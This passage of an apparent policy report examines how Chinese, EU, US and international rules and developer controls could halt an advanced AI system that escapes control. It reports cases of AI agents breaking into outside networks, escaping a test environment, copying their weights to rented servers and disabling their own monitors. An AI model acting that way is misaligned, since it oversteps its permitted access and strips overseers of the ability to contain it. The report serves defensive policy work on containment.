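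For a service based abroad, Article 20 has the CAC notify the "relevant organs" to take technical measures, which in practice means blocking it on Chinese networks. The model keeps running elsewhere, as it does after a withdrawal from the EU market. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced US models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Blocking Mythos would not stop an agent on an American server from attacking a Chinese power company. If the damage were severe, Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law would let the police ministry freeze the foreign company's assets.

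### Closure and loss of licences

The National People's Congress's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) contains the harshest penalties. Under Article 69, officials can revoke the business licence of a network operator that fails to stop prohibited content, delete it, keep records or report it. They can also suspend the operator's business or close its website or app. For ordinary violations, they may take these measures only if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, they must impose one of these measures and a fine of CNY 2 million to 10 million (about $280,000 to $1.4 million).

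The amendments to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 let officials fine a company up to CNY 500,000 as a first step, according to *China's amended cybersecurity law takes effect*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Previously, officials first had to show that the company had ignored an order or that the breach was aggravated.

Officials can also close a service under Article 64 for failing to check its users' real identities. But Article 61, which covers operators that fail to secure their networks or respond properly to incidents, provides only for warnings, correction orders and fines, even when critical infrastructure loses its main functions. A messaging app could be closed for allowing anonymous accounts, while a laboratory whose poorly secured agent knocked out a power grid would face a fine of at most CNY 10 million under Article 61. Other laws may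 fill part of this gap. For instance, the Data Security Law allows officials to suspend a business after a large data leak.

### Emergency powers

During a cybersecurity incident, Article 57 requires operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. Officials could reasonably read this as including an instruction to disconnect or switch off an AI agent. The duty applies to all network operators, which Article 76 defines to include anyone who owns or manages a network. If an agent had copied itself to rented machines, officials could require the cloud company as well as the developer to act.

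Article 58 applies earlier, when provincial or national officials find that a network poses "relatively significant" security risks. They can summon the company's legal representative or chief executive, and the company must then make the changes they require. Officials can do this before any incident, so Article 58 may be the most useful procedure for a model that has behaved alarmingly but done no damage. They would still have to find out about the behaviour and treat a dangerous model as a network risk.

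Article 60 is far more drastic. It lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to protect national security and public order, or to deal with a major emergency. The State Council, China's cabinet, must make or approve the decision. A restriction could stop an agent in one city from reaching targets elsewhere, but the agent would keep running on its own servers. The restriction would also disrupt hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to contain the agent, and it would not stop copies that had already left the region.

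The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, which gives officials a reason to prepare for them, but it does not create a power to turn off a model, which would have to come from legislation. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law places incidents that grow into wider emergencies under the Emergency Response Law. Depending on the type of emergency, this law lets governments restrict the use of equipment, control an area's electricity supply or suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. These measures could shut down a data centre whether or not the model inside was on sale. Officials do not appear to have used them against an AI system.

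### What the safety frameworks say about loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance, comes closest to addressing an AI system that escapes human control. Its first edition, published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. According to The Straits Times, Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Version 2.0 also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

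Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new principle a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang believes the core objective has moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, treats version 2.0 as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Version 2.0 shows that they take loss of control seriously, but because it is guidance, it cannot authorize an official to order a halt or legally require a company to build an off switch.

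Version 3.0, issued in September 2026, has not changed this. In it, TC260 calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, so it evidently considers that system unfinished. TC260 also writes that models acting unexpectedly raise new doubts about whether people can interrupt them. The framework may still influence enforcement. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, that regulators can use the framework to assess companies.

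Guidelines that the CAC and other departments issued in May 2026 are more practical. They tell developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. They also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The Straits Times describes these points as requirements, but regulators would probably need another law to punish a developer that ignored them.

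No binding rule on halting an escaped system appears to have followed by early December 2026. A senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. According to AiSeek, the safety standards officials described in November would address the possibility of AI escaping human control.

Even a binding rule would have limited effect on the open models that many Chinese companies publish, because nobody can update or repair every copy, as version 3.0 acknowledges.

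### Services that have gone offline

The best-documented recent removals are of virtual companions. New rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and three of China's largest technology companies withdrew features that let users create characters with fixed personalities. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, gives the dates:

| Service | Notice to users | Removal |
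|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Yuanbao | Not reported | June |
| ByteDance's Doubao | 3 July | 15 July |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 4 July | 10 July for human-like and user-created agents; 15 July for other agent functions |

The features therefore disappeared six to 12 days after ByteDance and Alibaba announced the change. ByteDance attributed the decision to "product function adjustments". An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested both regulatory compliance and weak commercial prospects as reasons. No report mentions a suspension order.

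The companies may have removed more than they had to. The new rules apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, not to productivity tools. But according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), the withdrawn features also supported language learning and scenario-based writing. Some users protested at losing their companions and past conversations.

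The CAC has also acted directly. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September a nationwide campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts. The grounds were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The published totals do not separate closures from milder measures or show how long each case took.

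None of these cases concerned a model acting on its own. Chinese regulators may have faced such a case in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. They do not appear to have suspended the model.

### Broad discretion over public services

Chinese officials have more freedom to act against a public AI service than American officials would have under either proposal before Congress. They do not have to show a risk of catastrophe or persuade a judge first. A regulator could also suspend a misbehaving public AI agent without waiting for new legislation, because a vague phrase such as "serious circumstances" can cover a danger that nobody predicted when the rules were written.

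Closing a company's business or revoking its licence takes time, because China's law on administrative penalties normally entitles the company to a hearing first, with at least seven working days' notice. The company can then sue, although the penalty usually stays in force during the case. Officials who need to act quickly therefore have good reason to use an Article 58 meeting instead, which is not a penalty and requires no hearing. The company is likely to cooperate because it will need the same regulators to accept its next filing.

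The same discretion lets regulators act against a service over political speech as easily as over a security flaw. It also makes mistakes hard to correct, because if a company gives in after a private meeting, there may be no published decision for a court or a competitor to examine.

Discretion is much less useful against a model that has no public users. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts such models, so officials cannot use the rules on filing, inspection and suspension. In the earlier example, a Chinese laboratory's unreleased agent enters a logistics company's server. Because the laboratory owns a network, officials could use the Cybersecurity Law to demand that it disconnect the agent. If the laboratory refused, the fine under Article 61 would start at CNY 50,000 (about $7,000) and exceed CNY 500,000 only if the consequences were severe. The police could also investigate the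 intrusion under Article 29, which bans hacking, but they would have to decide whether an act that nobody at the laboratory had instructed counts as the laboratory's own.

If the agent had stayed inside the laboratory and only disabled its own monitor, there might be no cybersecurity incident, in which case officials would have to rely on Article 58 or informal pressure.

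## Could these rules stop a fast-moving advanced system in time?

The current rules could rarely stop a fast-moving AI system in time, because officials usually have to wait for the developer to notice a problem and report it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly on 11 and 12 July 2026, and OpenAI found out a week later. Even if an official had ordered a halt as soon as OpenAI reported the break-in, it would have been too late. A developer that notices a problem at once can quickly stop a model running on its own machines, but nobody can reliably stop every copy once other people have them.

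### From the first sign to the halt

Before an official order can stop a system, the developer must detect a problem, recognise that it has to be reported, and report it. An authority must then decide what to order, and engineers must carry out the order.

The table gives the shortest and the usual time for each step. "Law" marks a limit or waiting period in a legal text, "voluntary" a limit that developers accept by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and "observed" what happened in a 2026 case. The observed figures are only examples because there are so few cases.

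| Step | Where | Shortest | Usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | EU and US | 7 to 8 days (observed: Hugging Face) | About 2 months (observed: false police tip) |
| Detect | China | No legal limit; no public figure | No legal limit; no public figure |
| Recognise as reportable | EU and US | 1 day to link the agents to the break-in (observed: Hugging Face) | No separate legal limit |
| Recognise as reportable | China | No separate legal limit | No separate legal limit |
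| Report | EU | 2 days, for critical infrastructure (voluntary) | 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach (voluntary) |
| Report | US | 24 hours, for imminent danger (law, California) | 15 days (law, California) |
| Report | China | 1 hour, for critical infrastructure (law) | 4 hours (law) |
| Decide | EU | Same day (law sets no minimum in urgent cases) | 14 days (law); no halt ordered in the Commission's first 126 days with the power (observed) |
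| Decide | US | Within a week of the model's wide release (observed: June export order) | Unknown, with only one case |
| Decide | China | Same day (law sets no minimum for suspending a service) | At least 7 working days to revoke a licence (law) |
| Carry out | EU | Same day, if the authority demands it (law) | Up to 15 working days for AI systems (law); no fixed limit for models |
| Carry out | US | About 5 hours (observed: June export order) | Unknown, with only one case |
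| Carry out | China | No fixed limit | 6 to 12 days (observed: companion features that companies withdrew without a known order) |

The five-hour figure is an upper limit. Anthropic received the export order at 5:21 p.m., and by 10:36 p.m. the Associated Press had reported that both models were offline.

Most reporting deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. New York's will start even later, when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so the time it spends deciding whether an incident meets the definition will not count toward the deadline.

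A rough calculation shows that slow detection can add far more delay than a long reporting deadline. Suppose a model breaks into another company's network and the developer notices after two months, then takes one day to recognise the problem and the Code's full five days to report it. Even if the European Commission ordered a halt that day and the developer obeyed at once, the break-in would be about 66 days old. Replacing the Code's five days with China's four hours would cut the total to about 61 days. If the developer had instead noticed within a week and still taken six days to recognise and report the problem, the total would have been at most 13 days.

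A law could require companies to look for incidents, though it cannot set a deadline for noticing them. Anthropic found that a model had entered three outside organisations only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past runs. If developers had to review the records of every risky test within seven days, effective reviews would catch most incidents within about a week. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, which suggests general gaps in monitoring.

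Victims can also help developers detect incidents sooner. With the more reliable attribution that GovAI recommends, Hugging Face could have warned OpenAI by 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

### Why the developer has to act first

Only the developer can complete all five steps without waiting for anyone else, because it has the logs, passwords and machines and does not need legal authority to stop its own agent. Even China's rules allow up to five hours before the national regulator hears of a serious incident at an ordinary company. The July attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two days, so five hours would have been about a tenth of that time.

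The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October reflect this. They ask developers to prepare for a halt before they start an agent:

- write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically;
- build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity after an incident or near miss;
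- use single-use infrastructure where possible.

The first two items matter most for speed. If the policy requires an agent to stop when it contacts an address outside its permitted list, software can cut the connection in the time an employee would take to open the alert. Single-use infrastructure makes this less disruptive, since engineers can discard a test machine without losing anything other projects need.

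This conflicts somewhat with the agencies' wish to involve executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. If engineers had to brief an executive before every pause, the fast mechanisms would be of little use at night. A sensible reading is that software or the engineer on duty makes the first stop, and executives decide whether the project stays stopped.

The organisations under attack face the same problem. On 3 December, after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. With advance authorisation, a hospital's night engineer could disconnect a server without first having to find the director.

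All of this assumes that the developer's controls still work on the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It added that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A developer could follow every federal practice and still be unable to shut down its model in time.

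### One emergency in four settings

Suppose a Californian developer's model starts breaking into hospital networks in Europe and China. Who can stop it depends mostly on where the model is running.

**The model runs in the developer's cloud.** This is the easiest case. The developer can block the customer whose agent is responsible, or stop serving the model altogether. If the developer rents its machines, the owner of those machines can turn them off. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available in June, so a developer can remove one model and keep serving the others.

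Officials can act here too, but their powers are limited. In an urgent case, the European Commission can order the model off the EU market if the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. That would not stop a customer in Brazil from using it to attack a hospital in Lyon. China can block the service on its own networks, but people abroad could still use the model against targets in China. The US Commerce Department could try another export order, but a developer able to check its users' citizenship could keep serving Americans. After the model is halted, the hospitals would still have to remove anything the agent left on their computers.

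When a model is in internal use, there are no customers to cut off, but the developer's engineers can end the run, cancel the agents' passwords and disconnect the machines. If the machines are rented, their owner could also stop the model, but a developer with its own data centre has no outside owner who could step in.

Regulators have little legal authority in this case. An EU withdrawal order affects only a system's availability on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers research. An American export order could block foreign employees' access to the model but leave their American colleagues free to run it. California's Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction, but only after learning about the attack and gathering evidence. Chinese officials could probably order a Chinese laboratory to disconnect its agent, but they have no such authority over a laboratory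 in California.

If a thief, or the model itself, copies the weights to a rented server in another country, the copy will keep running after the developer switches off the original. Only people with access to the server can stop the copy, normally the hosting company, the customer who rents the machine, or the local police. The developer can ask the hosting company to disconnect the server, and a cooperative company could do so the same day.

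If the host refuses, the Californian developer and its government have to persuade a foreign authority to act, because an American or European order to the developer has no effect on the server. If the server is in China, officials there could use the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to stop an incident from spreading. If a foreign government took the weights for its own use, no regulator has a legal way to reach the copy, and diplomats and intelligence agencies would have to deal with it.

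**If the developer has openly published the weights,** each person who downloaded the model can shut down only their own copy. The developer can take down its download page, and platforms such as Hugging Face can remove theirs. Officials can order both removals within their territory. But a recall works best when the seller knows who bought the product, and the publisher of an open model usually has no complete list of who has it.

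Police may still be able to find the person whose copy of the model is attacking the hospitals and seize the machine running it, but another user could start the same attack the next day. Governments would have to focus mostly on protecting the targets by warning hospitals, blocking hostile traffic and fixing the flaws the model exploits. Fast reporting still helps because hospitals need to know about a flaw before they can fix it.

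The difference between the cases also affects when officials should act. One order to one company may be enough to stop the system while the weights are still on the developer's machines, but once a copy leaves, that order stops only the original. A legal test that requires proof of harm before officials can act is therefore most dangerous in the hours before the weights get out.

### Agreeing the triggers in advance

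Much of the delay in recognising an incident and deciding how to respond comes from arguments about whether it is serious enough to act on. Governments and developers could settle some of these arguments beforehand.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model to the public. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment.

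Suppose the document claims that the weights cannot leave the company's servers. If engineers find a copy elsewhere, that is an incident even if nobody has used the copy, and there is no need to debate casualties or damages. This would save days in a case like the one above, but the proposal has two weaknesses. A developer that writes vague claims will rarely contradict them, so somebody outside the company would need to approve the wording. The document is also due before public release, so a model that the company never means to release, such as the internal model behind most of the July attack, might not have one.

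Triggers could go into documents that developers already write. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, compare China's rules with the EU's Code and US state laws and find growing agreement on the use of frontier safety policies, in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. They recommend that China make these policies mandatory, but match them to the prevention and monitoring phases of its emergency system, not to the response and recovery phases. A safety policy can therefore specify when to raise the alarm, but a separate rule would be needed to settle who will halt the model.

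A trigger also has to be something an engineer can check. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is reasonable for planning, but at the start of an incident nobody can be sure whether oversight is still adequate. People can apply a narrower test, such as whether an agent has switched off its monitor, within minutes.

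### Automatic containment and orders to computing providers

Automatic containment is the fastest of the proposals, and developers could adopt it without waiting for a new law. It suits tests especially well, since stopping a test harms few outsiders. Legislators could make the federal practices on planned responses and rapid termination a condition for running highly capable agents with little supervision. An inspector could then check in advance that the containment mechanism works, which is easier than judging a company's conduct after a system escapes.

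It cannot help with behaviour that the monitoring misses, or with copies on other people's machines. For those copies, governments could issue orders to computing providers, which rent out the large machines that advanced models run on. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required these companies to be able to shut down a customer's machines. Such an order would help in three of the four settings if the model was on rented machines in the government's territory. It would do little about small open models that people run on their own computers.

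Cloud providers would need precise instructions, because they may have thousands of customers in one data centre and may not know which of them is running the model. An order that named specific accounts or machines could take effect quickly, while an order to "stop the model" might lead the provider to cut off too much or too little. Some cloud companies also build competing models or own shares in the developers they supply, so it would be better for an official to give the order and take responsibility for it than to leave the choice to the company.

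### Direct lines and the Manchester Compact

When a copy of the system is abroad, the slowest step may be finding someone in the other government who can act. Police partly solve this problem for cybercrime through the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours. The United States and most EU countries are members, but China is not. A similar arrangement for AI incidents would be most useful between the United States and China, though it would also be hardest to set up between them.

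A phone call can pass on a warning, but each government would also need a domestic rule that let it disconnect a server at another country's request, and a reason to trust the caller. A stolen copy of a leading model is so valuable that the government that finds it might want to study it before deleting it. The country asking for help would have to reveal an embarrassing failure to a rival and then take that rival's word that the copy was gone. This is a serious weakness, though a warning could still protect hospitals in both countries.

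Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that governments draft agreements before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly when politics allow. It cites the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer treaty, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft was ready years before countries agreed to it. Governments could prepare an agreement on halting copied models in the same way, but they would first have to agree on the main obligations, the wording, and how to carry out and enforce the deal. Even quick adoption would be too slow for an attack already under way, so the agreement would help with the next emergency.

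The UK wants to start on something broader. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the UK hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are quick to report incidents;
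- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a good place for such talks because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. The first two aims would address detection, reporting and the ability to intervene. But the published outline does not define an incident, set a deadline or specify who could order a halt. G20 agreements are also not usually binding. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may be more specific.

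The compact would speed up a halt most if it included a shared list of triggers, a contact point in each country and a short deadline for warning other governments. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would set a short domestic deadline by requiring reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. It would cover data centres, but because it concerns attacks on essential services, it would not by itself require a developer to report its own agent's escape.

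### What a fast halt could cost

Halting systems faster also means halting more of them by mistake. If a monitor had wrongly stopped one in every thousand of the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed, it would have caused about 141 false alarms, compared with real break-ins at three organisations. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them or make the triggers less sensitive. How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on what it stops. Restarting a test may take an afternoon, so a sensitive trigger is reasonable there. For a public service, the monitor could start by automatically blocking one customer or one tool, and people could decide on anything larger.

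Some customers depend on a model so heavily that a sudden halt could injure someone. This objection becomes stronger as hospitals, banks and power companies build models into their daily work. In June, Anthropic's customers could at least fall back on its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Regulators could require companies that run essential services to keep a tested alternative ready, as hospitals keep generators. An alternative from the same developer might fail for the same reason, so the most important services would need one from another developer. Until they have it, officials will hesitate to order a halt, sometimes with good reason.

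A government could also use a fast power against a company it dislikes. Greenberg Traurig describes the June order as the first known time the US has used export controls in this way. Officials issued the order within a week of Fable 5's wide release but took another 18 days to reverse it.

Triggers agreed in advance would reduce this danger, because an official would have to point to a listed event. But someone would still have to judge whether the event had happened, so companies would still need early review by a court.

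The fear of falling behind rivals is harder to answer, but it is exaggerated for a halt of a few days. A developer that stops its best model loses time to competitors, and a government may worry that a foreign laboratory will keep going. But OpenAI paused some of its training after the July break-in anyway, so letting agents run unchecked did not save it any time. Shared triggers would also hold competitors to the same rule.

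The objection is stronger against a halt that lasts months. No government can easily check whether a rival's laboratory has stopped an internal model, and a country that honours an agreement could lose ground to one that cheats. This is a good argument against relying on long halts without some means of verification, but not against giving someone the power to stop an agent immediately and review the decision a few days later.
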